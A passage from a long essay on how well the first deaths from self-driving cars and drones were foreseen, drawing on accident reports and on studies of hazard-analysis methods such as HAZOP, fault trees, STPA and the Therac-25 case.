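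If that is right, the pathway is much older than automation, since drivers have always been able to press the wrong pedal. Automation could still have contributed if he believed that the car was in control and would stop by itself. Either way, first headlines are a poor basis for grading a death, since a researcher who relied on them in June would have compared the wrong pathway with the wrong list.

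The death reported in October 2026 is more like the one in Tempe. At about 2.35 in the morning, a 71-year-old man walked onto Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California, and a Tesla going about 70 miles an hour hit him. The driver said that Full Self-Driving was on. *Man Dies After Being Mowed Down by Self-Driving Tesla, Police Say* (Landymore, 2026) reports that dashcam video shows the car braking and steering left, but that the police statement leaves open whether the driver or the software was responsible.

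As in Tempe, a pedestrian was crossing at night where drivers don't expect one, in front of a car that a human was supervising. This time, either the driver or the car reacted. Even with the braking force that police measured in Tempe, a car going 70 miles an hour needs nearly 180 feet to stop, so an alert human driver might have hit him too. At least one other vehicle struck the man as he lay on the road, so the Tesla may not have caused his death.

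The pattern seen at Williston, an inattentive driver relying on the car, has also recurred. A week before the Vallejo death, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving hit a police car that had stopped at the scene of another crash on the same freeway. The Tesla's driver had allegedly fallen asleep, and two officers went to hospital. NHTSA is separately investigating crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the software failed to tell drivers to take over. This failure is especially dangerous because complacent drivers most need the warning in those conditions. All of these problems were foreseeable after 2016.

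### Cars with nobody in them

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has run cars without a human driver since 2020. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, out of more than 1,600 collisions that led to police reports. In two of the fatal collisions, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind.

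The other fatal collision was in Dallas that month. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) placed it on Maple Avenue late on a Friday night. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a man who had just left a shop stepped into the road. The Waymo detected him from about 150 feet away and began to slow from 24 miles an hour. An SUV going the other way hit him first and threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's lane. He struck the side of the Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 miles an hour, and died in hospital.

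A car with no human driver was not the striking vehicle in any of Waymo's three fatal collisions up to August, though that count covers only one company. A crash in Phoenix on 16 November followed the usual pattern, with a speeding car running into a stopped Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026) reports that one person had life-threatening injuries, apparently the driver of the speeding car.

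Just before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's record looked much like Waymo's, with other vehicles doing nearly all the hitting. Waymo's record is better evidence because it covers more than 1,600 collisions, compared with Uber's 37, and because no safety driver is there to correct the software's mistakes before they cause a crash. But it can still miss a rare way for a death to happen. The collisions that came closest to a death were two in which a driverless car hit a pedestrian who survived.

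On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) notes that a human driver would probably have stopped where they were. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, so this is another case, like the pole beside the Michigan robot, in which a precaution caused an injury. Six years earlier, NHTSA's 12 topics had included how a car should behave after a crash, but a heading of that kind scores only a 1. Cruise paid the woman about $10 million, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

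The other collision, like the one in Tempe, involved a pedestrian crossing between junctions. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The company said that the child had run out directly in front of the car and that the car had slowed from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child (Semafor, *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident*, 2026). The child had minor injuries.

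Here the software braked hard for a person crossing in the wrong place, which Uber's had not done. Its task was also easier, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and a car needs almost seven times as much road to stop from Uber's 44 miles an hour as from 17. In November 2026 Waymo suspended freeway driving in the United States after a ban in California, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). During the suspension, its cars will stay off the roads where a late reaction is most likely to kill someone.

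## Drones: several candidates for the first death

A drone carries nobody, so a crash can kill only people on the ground or in another aircraft. Excluding deliberate killings by armed drones, at least five accidents could be considered the first fatal one, depending on whether model aircraft and farm machines count as drones and whether the drone has to hit anyone.

| Accident | Who died | What happened | Claim to be the first |
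|---|---|---|---|
| Kinshasa, October 2006 | A woman in the street | A Belgian surveillance drone lost power after take-off | Reported as the first civilian killed by accident by a military drone |
| Imsil, South Korea, August 2009 | The pilot | A crop-spraying helicopter flew backwards into him | The earliest here by a drone doing civilian work |
| Incheon, South Korea, May 2012 | An engineer | An unmanned helicopter hit its own control van | "Possibly" the first accidental drone death, according to a blog |
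| New York, September 2013 | A hobbyist | His model helicopter hit him | Reported as only the second death by model helicopter |
| London, August 2016 | A woman in a car | The car crashed as police followed it from a prison where someone had reported a drone | Reported as the first drone death outside military use |

Another candidate is an unconfirmed killing by a drone that chose its own target. In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that armed drones or autonomous weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters the year before. It gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, as an example of an autonomous weapon. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, or identify anyone it had killed. "Remotely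 engaged" could also mean that people were steering. Even if the killing happened, the weapon was built to kill, so the death would not be an accident whose foresight could be graded.

### A boulevard in Kinshasa

In 2006 a Belgian unit flew B-Hunter surveillance drones for a European Union force sent to the Democratic Republic of Congo during its elections. On 3 October one of the drones took off from N'Dolo airport in the capital, Kinshasa, lost both engines and crashed on the Boulevard Triomphal, about a kilometre away. It killed a woman and then burst into flames. The fire injured three more people, and FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported that spectators might have started it.

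On the day of the crash, Reuters' *Belgian drone crash kills woman in Congo capital* (2006) quoted the force's spokesman as saying that the drone had been coming in to land and that someone might have shot it down. Months later, FlightGlobal's *Belgian B-Hunters damaged, but no link with fatal crash* attributed the crash to a "technical failure", though Belgian investigators were still trying to explain how both engines had stopped at once.

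The reported height is also odd. The force said the engines failed when the drone was five or six metres up, and that the drone kept rising and then glided. To cover a kilometre from six metres, it would have had to travel more than 160 metres forward for every metre it lost, and the best gliders manage about 70 metres. It could have gained some height by slowing down, but probably not enough. Either the engines kept some power for a while or the height is wrong. This matters because a pilot whose engines fade has some time to steer away from people.

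A Belgian drone had already fallen on the city on 28 July, when a gunman shot down another of the unit's four B-Hunters as it came in to land at the same airport. FlightGlobal reported that the crash injured six people on the ground and set fire to a house. The unit responded by flying higher, which made the drones harder to shoot but their pictures worse. This did not protect people in Kinshasa from a drone that fell for another reason, such as a failure just after take-off.

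After the death, Dewar Donnithorne-Tait, who ran a training institute for the drone industry's trade association, told FlightGlobal that military developers had not generally treated the energy of a ground impact "as a design parameter", except in recovering the aircraft safely. Designers can reduce that energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed, by making a drone lighter or slower, or by fitting a parachute. Military drones flew over battlefields or in airspace closed to other traffic, so their designers had little reason to think about the people underneath.

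Other engineers had thought about them. In 2005 Weibel and Hansman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a safety analysis of unmanned aircraft that covered two hazards, collision in the air and impact with the ground. In simplified form, the calculation for the ground is:

expected deaths per flying hour = failures per hour × area hit × people per unit of area × chance that a person hit dies

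If a drone fails once in 1,000 flying hours, hits an area of 10 square metres and kills half the people it hits, it would cause one death in 20,000 flying hours over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre. Over countryside with 10 people per square kilometre, it would cause one in 20 million. According to Donnithorne-Tait, civil agencies already tended to tell operators to keep away from populated areas.

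The Kinshasa death scores 2 for foresight because people had already written that a drone could fail and fall on someone, and that cities were the wrong place to fly. The score would rise to 3 if a Belgian risk assessment had described engine failure on take-off from N'Dolo. Nobody had acted on the danger in Kinshasa, where the force flew from an airport inside the city.

### Fifteen metres from the pilot

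An accident on a Korean farm is the best documented of the five candidates, because the flight recorder survived and the government's accident investigators published *Final Report UAV RMAX L17 (S7044), near Imsil-gun South Korea* (2010). On 3 August 2009 an agricultural cooperative was spraying crops with a Yamaha RMAX, an unmanned helicopter 3.6 metres long that weighs up to 94 kilograms. About 20 seconds after take-off, the helicopter flew backwards into its pilot, who died from an open fracture of the thigh.

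*UAV, near Imsil-gun South Korea, 2009*, a summary of the investigation, traces the accident to a trim switch. Trim adds a constant push to one of the controls so the pilot doesn't have to keep holding the stick. Somebody had left the switch three units nose-up, and a helicopter with its nose up moves backwards. The pilot had not noticed the setting, and had not turned on satellite positioning once the signal was available. He tried to stop the helicopter but did not push the control far enough, and it covered 18 metres in six seconds.

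The crew had moved about 15 metres away before take-off, the safety distance at the time. A machine moving at three metres a second covers that in five seconds, in which the pilot had to notice the wrong movement, work out which control would correct it and push hard enough. The investigators decided that the distance was too short and asked Yamaha to reconsider it. They also found that the manual did not tell pilots to check that the trim was at zero, and suggested that Yamaha could prevent the engine from starting unless the trim was at zero.

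If the 15-metre distance was in writing, this death scores 2. Whoever set the distance must have thought that the helicopter might move towards its pilot, but the trim switch was missing from the checklist. In this case people had also acted on the warning, but the safeguard was too weak.

An analyst using the formula for ground impacts would have missed this accident, because the formula spreads people evenly over the land, but a crew stands next to the drone on every flight. Impact energy would also have been a poor guide, because the helicopter was moving at about jogging pace and its spinning rotor was probably far more dangerous than its speed. In June 2024 a Japanese farm drone spraying herbicide drifted sideways against its pilot's intention as it landed, and a turning propeller seriously injured an assistant, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board (2026).

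### The van at Incheon

On 10 May 2012 an S-100 Camcopter, an unmanned helicopter made by the Austrian company Schiebel, crashed into its own control van at Incheon, a port west of Seoul. The crash killed a Schiebel engineer and injured the two Korean pilots. AFP's *Spy drone crash kills engineer in S. Korea* (2012) reported that the three had been testing the drone for the South Korean military and that fire destroyed the van. Police said all three were controlling the drone from inside the van, but *GPS loss kicked off fatal drone crash* (Marks, 2012) described the engineer as assisting the pilots.

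North Korea had been jamming GPS signals since 28 April. According to a report quoted in Lemondronor's *GPS loss kicked off fatal drone crash*, the jamming had affected 666 passenger planes, and on the day of the accident it forced a coastguard helicopter to abandon a take-off at Gimpo, Seoul's other main airport.

The Korean investigators were trying to find out what had interrupted the signal and to recover data from the control electronics, little of which had survived. The fire had also burned the recorders on the drone and in the ground station, according to AIN's *UAV Crash in Korea Linked To GPS Jamming* (2012). The press therefore got its explanation mainly from Schiebel. The company confirmed that the drone had lost GPS but said this should not have brought it down. It blamed "incorrect handling and omissions" over several minutes and said the crew did not seem to have followed the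 emergency procedures properly.

Schiebel had an obvious interest in blaming the crew, as Litton had in blaming Ford for the lockout being off, but its explanation could still be right. The Camcopter had several inertial measurement units, which sense turning and acceleration so that software can estimate the aircraft's position without satellites. Small measurement errors build up. An uncorrected constant error of a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity would put the estimate about 160 metres out after three minutes (½ × 0.0098 × 180²). Better units drift more slowly, but a crew that has lost GPS cannot wait indefinitely, so several minutes of mistakes could plausibly cause a crash.

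Jamming is the most likely reason for the lost signal, given how many other aircraft it affected, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Schiebel pointed out that tall buildings can also block GPS. Later writers have been more certain. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) says that a jamming attack caused the crash and leaves out the crew's part. *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 196544*, a user-written entry on Aviation Safety Network, marks the investigation report as completed but cites only press coverage.

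A later crash makes jamming more believable but also shows that early explanations can be unreliable. When a South Korean Heron drone crashed in November 2024, officials blamed a mechanical fault. Military investigators later concluded that North Korean jamming had brought it down, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korean reconnaissance drone crashed after North Korean GPS attack* (2025).

Incheon scores 2, provided that Schiebel's emergency procedures were in writing. The company had foreseen that the drone might lose GPS and that the crew would then have to recover it safely. Incheon would score 3 if the manual had also warned that a mishandled recovery could crash the drone into its own control van. Raytheon, a defence company that sells jam-resistant antennas, told reporters in early April that North Korea was jamming from vehicles. If anyone printed that before 10 May, it would strengthen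 the case for a 2 but not raise the score, because it doesn't mention a crash into the van.

### A model helicopter and a car crash

Roman Pirozek, 19, died on 5 September 2013 in a Brooklyn park when his own model helicopter struck his head. The model had a span of four and a half feet, according to Time's *Teenager Killed by Remote Control Helicopter* (2013). An official said he was in the middle of a trick, according to The Washington Times (2013).

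Pirozek was not the first person to die this way, whether his helicopter is called a drone or a model. Flying's *Teen Dies After RC Helicopter Accident* dates the last recorded death from a radio-controlled aircraft to 2003, before Kinshasa. If models count as drones, the first death was therefore in 2003 or earlier.

His flying club's website had extensive safety rules, including those of the national model aircraft association, according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *man killed by own toy helicopter*. These rules would score at least a 1 if they were on the site before the accident. A rule about keeping the blades away from the pilot would raise the score to 2, and one against flying tricks too close to the pilot's head would raise it to 3. In that case his death, like the Michigan robot death, would have followed a written warning that the victim could easily have known about.

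The London death in August 2016 has the weakest link to a drone. At about 3 a.m. somebody reported one flying around Wandsworth Prison. Officers saw a car leave and followed it. Ten minutes later it crashed, killing a woman in her twenties, and the police watchdog opened an inquiry. *Woman accidentally killed in London drone incident* (Cafolla, 2016) does not establish that anyone in the car had flown the drone. It repeats the claim that this was the first drone-related death outside military use, but the farm accident in Korea happened seven years earlier.

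The grade depends on which list is used. The accident would probably score 0 on a list of ways drones can kill, since the drone hit nobody. But if the right list is one about police following cars, a crash is an ordinary entry. The Katy crash, in which a driver pressed the accelerator of a Tesla, raised the same problem, because the headline was about the new technology but the harm came through an older one.

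### Airliners and crowds

Regulators and the press worried mostly about a drone hitting an airliner or falling on a crowd. Even the Incheon accident raised questions about shared airspace. According to the drone news site that reprinted Marks's article, the accident might delay civil drones in American skies by several years.

No airliner is known to have crashed after an accidental collision with a drone, but a 2018 test showed that a drone can damage the structure of a smaller plane. The University of Dayton Research Institute fired a quadcopter weighing about two pounds at the wing of a small propeller plane at 238 miles an hour. It broke through the front edge and damaged the main spar, the beam that carries the wing's load. The test did not show how often collisions would happen or what one would do to an airliner. In March 2025 a South Korean military drone hit a parked army helicopter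 while landing and destroyed it, FlightGlobal reported. Nobody was hurt.

In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted one accident and six serious incidents involving both drones and crewed aircraft, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. EASA (2025) reported no fatal drone accidents that year. The agency still lists collision as a safety risk, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA details drone/crewed aircraft collision risk in its latest safety plan* explains that the popularity of small drones has made collisions more likely.

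Drones have not yet caused an airliner crash, but this is weak reassurance, because a rare disaster can account for most of the expected deaths and still be unlikely to cause the first one.

A falling drone killed a person in Kinshasa, though on a street and not in a crowd. Days before Pirozek's death, the legal writer Benjamin Wittes posted a video of a drone crashing into the stands at a sporting event. In *Domestic UAVs and Ground Safety Concerns* (Wittes, 2013), he treated the two accidents together as a reason to worry about people on the ground. The dangers were different, since keeping drones away from spectators would not have protected Pirozek.

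Of the four people in the table whom a drone hit, three were flying it or working with its crew. In the one death that EASA counted in 2023, an 8-kilogram model aircraft struck someone who was also there as a remote pilot, Unmanned Airspace reported. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counted no drone deaths that year, according to AVweb's *EU Air Accident Fatalities Declined in 2024*, so the count depends on the source. People who fly drones are near them on every flight, while a collision with another aircraft requires both to be in the same place at the same moment. Rules that keep drones away from airports and crowds have probably helped too, but the casualty figures can't separate their effect from the rarity of such collisions.

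Those rules depend on what operators tell the regulator. British investigators examined the case of a large racing drone, the Alauda Airspeeder, that went out of control and climbed to about 8,000 feet, into controlled airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority had allowed the flight without inspecting the aircraft, relying on the operator's written safety case, which contained several untrue statements. According to Flyer's *Accident Reports*, the investigators noted that even a small drone falling a few metres could kill someone.

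## Hazard analyses checked against accidents that happened

The warnings that came before the first deaths appeared in a patent, a letter or a training course. In the chemical industry, a team carries out a *hazard analysis*, a structured search for the ways a plant could cause harm, and files the result before the plant starts up. After an accident, an investigator can check the file to see whether the team foresaw it. A few researchers have compared the methods with dozens of accidents at once, which gives percentages as well as single cases.

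### One water heater, three methods

In a household water heater, an electric element heats water in a closed tank, a thermostat switches the element off at 60 degrees, and a relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high.

According to Miller and Lakhani's *PHAs* (2025), *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) dates back to a 1949 military procedure. The analyst takes one component at a time and asks how it could fail and what would happen then. In a hot-water tank, if the thermostat sticks on, the water overheats until the relief valve opens. If the relief valve sticks shut, nothing happens, because the thermostat still works. Both entries are correct, but neither covers a burst tank, which requires both failures at once.

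A *fault tree* works backwards from the accident. The analyst writes "tank bursts" at the top and asks what would have to happen to cause it. Here the thermostat has to stick on and the valve has to be stuck shut. The analyst then asks the same about each of those, and stops at events with a known rate. If the thermostat sticks on once in 100 years and the valve is stuck 2 per cent of the time, the tank bursts 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years. But that multiplication leaves out common cause failures, such as limescale disabling both parts. If that happens in one heater in a thousand each year, the rate is 0.0012, six times as high. An analyst who has left limescale out can't tell from the arithmetic that anything is missing, and psychologists have run experiments on whether people notice such gaps.

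A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) requires a team. The method comes from Imperial Chemical Industries, whose experiments explained the cyanide eruption in the Doughty case. Miller and Lakhani report that in 1963 three people from the company met regularly for several months to go through the design of a phenol plant. A HAZOP team divides the plant into sections and writes down what each is supposed to do. It then combines guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", with quantities such as flow and temperature, and discusses each combination.

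| Deviation | Possible cause | What could follow | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More temperature | Thermostat sticks on | Pressure rises and the tank bursts | Relief valve |
| Less temperature | Someone turns the thermostat down to save money | Bacteria grow in the tank | None |
| Less water | Someone drains the tank with the power on | The element overheats | None |
| Reverse flow | Pressure drops in the water main | Hot water runs back and scalds someone at a cold tap | None, so the team recommends a one-way valve |

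Three of these rows involve no broken part, so an FMEA would probably have missed them. But a guide word is only a prompt, and someone on the team still has to think of the cause. In the first row, a householder can remove the only safeguard by plugging a relief valve because he is tired of it dripping. The team will list this cause if one of its members has known someone to do it.

### The Finnish comparisons

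Jouko Suokas, a Finnish safety researcher, tested HAZOP and a method for analysing work tasks in his 1985 dissertation, described in Suokas, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*. He had people analyse the same object independently, and compared their results with those of other methods and with real accidents. According to Caseley, Guerra and Froome, *Measuring Hazard Identification*, he found that HAZOP identified 89 per cent of the hazards within its scope that any of the methods had found, and 71 per cent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports.

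The results also depended on who did the analysis. Analysts working separately found all the same hazards in only one of three HAZOP experiments. When Suokas also counted the deviations and standing conditions that lead to accidents, the share found by one analyst or team fell to as little as 50 per cent. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the methods' search procedure, which he thought was closer to following rules of thumb than an algorithm.

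Three years later Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, started from the accidents instead. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a databank, and identified what had contributed to each event. They then judged whether each of four methods, applied to the whole plant, would have found each contributor. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, a method for finding errors in operators' actions, and a large tree of management failings.

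Suokas and Pyy judged that the methods would have identified 55 per cent of the contributors to the incidents. The figure was 66 per cent for physical causes, 49 per cent for human ones and 33 per cent for those in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to find. Suokas and Pyy expected an analysis to cover management mostly in general terms, which would earn a 1 on the foresight scale, and seldom to identify the specific problem that contributed to the incident.

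The figures are the judgement of two researchers who already knew what had gone wrong, not the results of analyses that anyone carried out. Hindsight bias may have made 55 per cent too high. But a team that works at a plant knows things about it that a reader of incident reports does not, so the figure could instead be too low.

A list that contains 55 per cent of the contributors to accidents will seldom contain every contributor to a particular one. Suppose an accident has three contributors and analysts have a 0.55 probability of finding each, independently of the others. They would find all three in 17 per cent of cases (0.55³), none in 9 per cent (0.45³), and part of the pathway in the remaining 74 per cent. Finding part of the pathway scores 2 on the foresight scale, which is also the most common grade among the first deaths. The contributors to one accident probably tend to be all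 familiar or all strange, so analysts would find all or none of them more often than these figures suggest. Still, in this example they find at least one contributor 91 per cent of the time, and a safeguard against one contributor can be enough to interrupt the pathway.

### Later counts

Kaszniak's *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) drew on investigations by his employer, the US Chemical Safety Board, and criticised companies for still misapplying hazard analysis methods after 30 years. He studied 21 major incidents that together killed 39 people between 1998 and 2008, which MacGregor summarises in *Results Matter*. The most common failing was that the hazard analysis had missed a credible cause.

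That ranking does not show that hazard analyses are bad. When safeguards on the listed pathways work well, the accidents the Board investigates come mostly from unlisted ones. The same applies to first deaths.

Dutch records fit this explanation. In *Importance of indications of deviations for preventing incidents at Seveso sites*, Manuel, Spruijt and colleagues (2025) analysed 375 incidents between 2004 and 2023 at sites that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Few involved a failure of the technical controls that companies install after a HAZOP, such as extra cooling for a reactor that gets too hot. Many came from procedures instead, and Manuel and colleagues suspect that HAZOP misses hazards that arise from what people do.

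In 52 per cent of the incidents, nothing had properly indicated that the process was leaving its safe range. This figure is probably somewhat high, because the analysts looked for that failure first and stopped once they found it. Of the incidents with no proper indication, 36 per cent involved maintenance, inspection, cleaning, or plant start-up or shutdown. Most of the robot deaths that Layne counted also happened during maintenance.

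Some analyses were correct when written but became outdated as operations changed. At one Dutch site, 250 kilograms of oleum, a concentrated form of sulphuric acid, leaked from a steel pipe, and almost 1,700 workers had to take shelter. Oleum forms a layer on steel that protects it from corrosion. The company had gradually increased production until the flow became turbulent and wore the layer away, but nobody had treated the faster flow as a change that needed analysis. A similar leak had occurred five years earlier, but nobody had identified the cause.

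MacGregor measured omissions more directly by comparing HAZOPs of real oil and gas facilities with a rival method, which follows the flow through the plant and considers what would happen if each component failed. At one site the HAZOP listed 58 separate causes of trouble and the rival method listed 93. At another they listed 67 and 119. He favours the rival method, but a longer list does not necessarily include more of the accidents that will happen. The HAZOP team at the first site also found five causes that the rival method could not have found from the drawings, and that only people who worked there could have known about.

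In MacGregor's figures for that site, the HAZOP team listed 23 causes against the rival's 24 in the first section of the plant, but only 2 against 10 in the last. He suggests that the team was tired or had run out of time.

### What two lists both miss

Hazard analyses can be compared with accidents only after they happen, so Caseley and colleagues tried a quicker check, *capture-recapture*, which biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, tags them and puts them back. If half of a second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

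Hazard lists can stand in for the catches. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another, working separately, lists 30, of which 20 are also on the first list. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two-thirds, so its 40 are probably about two-thirds of all the hazards. That makes 60 in total. In general,

estimated total = (hazards on list 1 × hazards on list 2) / hazards on both

The two teams found 50 different hazards between them (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves about 10 that neither found.

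Estimating the total number of hazards from the overlap between two teams' lists works only if a hazard that one team finds is no easier than average for the other team to find. Suppose there are really 100 hazards, and 40 of them involve a chemical reaction that no chemist knows about. Neither team can list those 40, so the overlap stays the same and the estimate is still 60. The teams would think they had missed 10 hazards when they had missed 50.

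A milder version causes nearly as large an error. Suppose that half of 100 hazards are obvious, so each team has an 80 per cent chance of finding any one of them, and half are obscure, with a 10 per cent chance. On average, each team lists 45 hazards, and 32.5 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. The teams have found 57.5 between them, so they believe that about 5 are missing, when 42.5 are.

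If p is the chance that the first team finds a given hazard and q the chance that the second does, the estimate comes out at roughly

true total × (average of p × average of q) / (average of p × q)

The estimate is too low when both teams find the same hazards hard, because the average of the products is then larger than the product of the averages. If the teams have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high.

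Caseley and colleagues applied the method to two contractors competing for a British Ministry of Defence project for a piece of land vehicle equipment. Safety auditors matched the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the competition and again at the end.

| | Halfway, with optional extras | Halfway, without them | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 40 | 33 | 41 |
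| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 84 | 68 | 47 |
| Estimated number on neither | 20 | 12 | 1 |

The ministry dropped the extras, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns, where the number of hazards the contractors missed appears to fall from 12 to one. Caseley and colleagues warn that easy hazards can bias the method, but they trust the result partly because the contractors had the same requirements and safety standard, similar techniques and similarly qualified staff. These similarities make the comparison between the contractors fair, but they also make both contractors likely to overlook the same hazards. The estimate of one missing hazard is therefore better read as a minimum.

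The estimate also depends on the auditors' judgement. One contractor might list "human error" where the other listed poor training, a stressful workplace and inadequate manuals. A different auditor did the matching at the end, without seeing the earlier results. If that auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimate would have been 55 hazards in all, with about 4 on neither list. Differences between the two designs raise the estimate, because a hazard that exists in only one design looks like an omission by the other contractor.

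The contractors also disagreed about how serious the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they shared. In two cases, one contractor rated the hazard "negligible" and the other rated it "catastrophic". Most of the large disagreements could be due to differences between the designs, such as one using more toxic materials.

### The Therac-25

A hazard analysis can list the right hazard and still be useless if its ratings are poor. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. It massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to Leveson in *Medical Devices*.

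*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes in detail two of the overdoses, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return to skip past the other entries, which were correct. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and reported that it had given too small a dose. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to continue.

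The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, compared with the 180 his doctor had prescribed. He died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another man, who died on 1 May, before the first patient.

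The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. One part of the software set up the beam for the chosen mode, including magnets that took about eight seconds to adjust. Another part moved a turntable into the right position for that mode. If the operator corrected the mode from X-rays to electrons quickly enough, only the turntable changed. The beam was still set up for X-rays, and nothing checked that the two matched.

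Before the accidents, AECL's engineers drew up a fault tree and considered "computer selects wrong mode" as a possible failure. According to *System Safety*, from the Computing Cases collection of teaching cases, they assumed the software had no design faults because much of it came from the older Therac-6 and Therac-20 machines, which had run for years without detectable errors.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. One at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when new students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen. The fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate protective circuits kept the beam off. On the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software for that protection. The analysts had credited the older machines' good record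 to the software, but it was partly due to the circuits.

The Tyler deaths score 2 because the analysts had listed the computer choosing the wrong mode, but not an operator quickly correcting a typing mistake. Nobody had acted on the entry about the wrong mode.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machine and told users that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Months later a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. Staff x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that AECL's figure was one reason they had not suspected the machine.

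AECL later commissioned a fuller analysis, which *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes. Its fault trees gave all software events the same failure rate, one in 10,000 hours, which Leveson and Turner compared to assuming that every fault in a car is equally common. An outside consultant inspected the code that controlled the beam's energy and scanning and found no path that would cause a failure, but could not be confident that none existed. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer and, like the Wrights' bracing, also protected against faults nobody had found.

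Fleischman and Crawford describe a similar weakness in Boeing's analysis of its 737 Max airliner in *Once Again, We Need to Ask, "What Have We Learned from Hard Experience?"* New software could push the plane's nose down by mistake. Boeing listed the failure involved in the two fatal crashes, but rated it as less than catastrophic and calculated that it would happen once in 223 trillion flight hours. The whole fleet flew 118,000 hours in its first year, so by Boeing's figure the chance of the failure happening in that time was about one in two billion. Boeing used the analysis to justify relying on one sensor instead of two. An engineering adviser at the company had raised the problem of the single sensor three years before the crashes.

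### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The Therac-25's software had a coding error, but Leveson and Turner point out that most accidents involving computers come from mistakes in the requirements, where the software does what its designers asked for and the result is dangerous. Uber's test car in Tempe, for example, was designed to delay braking for a second.

Leveson argues, most recently in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), that FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP date from a time when accidents came mainly from parts that failed or conditions that drifted out of range. She says engineers using these methods tend to overlook harmful interactions between parts that work properly.

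Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone, including the hazard analysts, believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Scientists had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, as designed, which trapped the gas in the reactor. The reactor exploded, and the pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people.

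This accident resembles the cyanide eruption in that everyone relied on a false belief about a reaction. But Shell had better warning, because the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents, though no explosion, at its other sites. A better method of searching for hazards at Moerdijk might have led someone to question the belief, but passing on what the other sites knew would have been more direct.

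Leveson's own method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and then ask which commands would be unsafe and why a controller might give them. For the water heater, an unsafe command is "keep heating" when the water is already hot. The thermostat might give it because its sensor has come loose and is measuring the air in the cupboard, even though both devices still work. A HAZOP team could also find this under "more temperature", but STPA requires the team to consider what information the controller receives.

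She reports a test of HAZOP and STPA at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team analysed its system for removing carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design lacked a function to cut off a gas supply when another unit shut down. The HAZOP had not identified the need for this function. A separate team then applied STPA using only information from before the plant opened, without knowing about the fire. It found the cause with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

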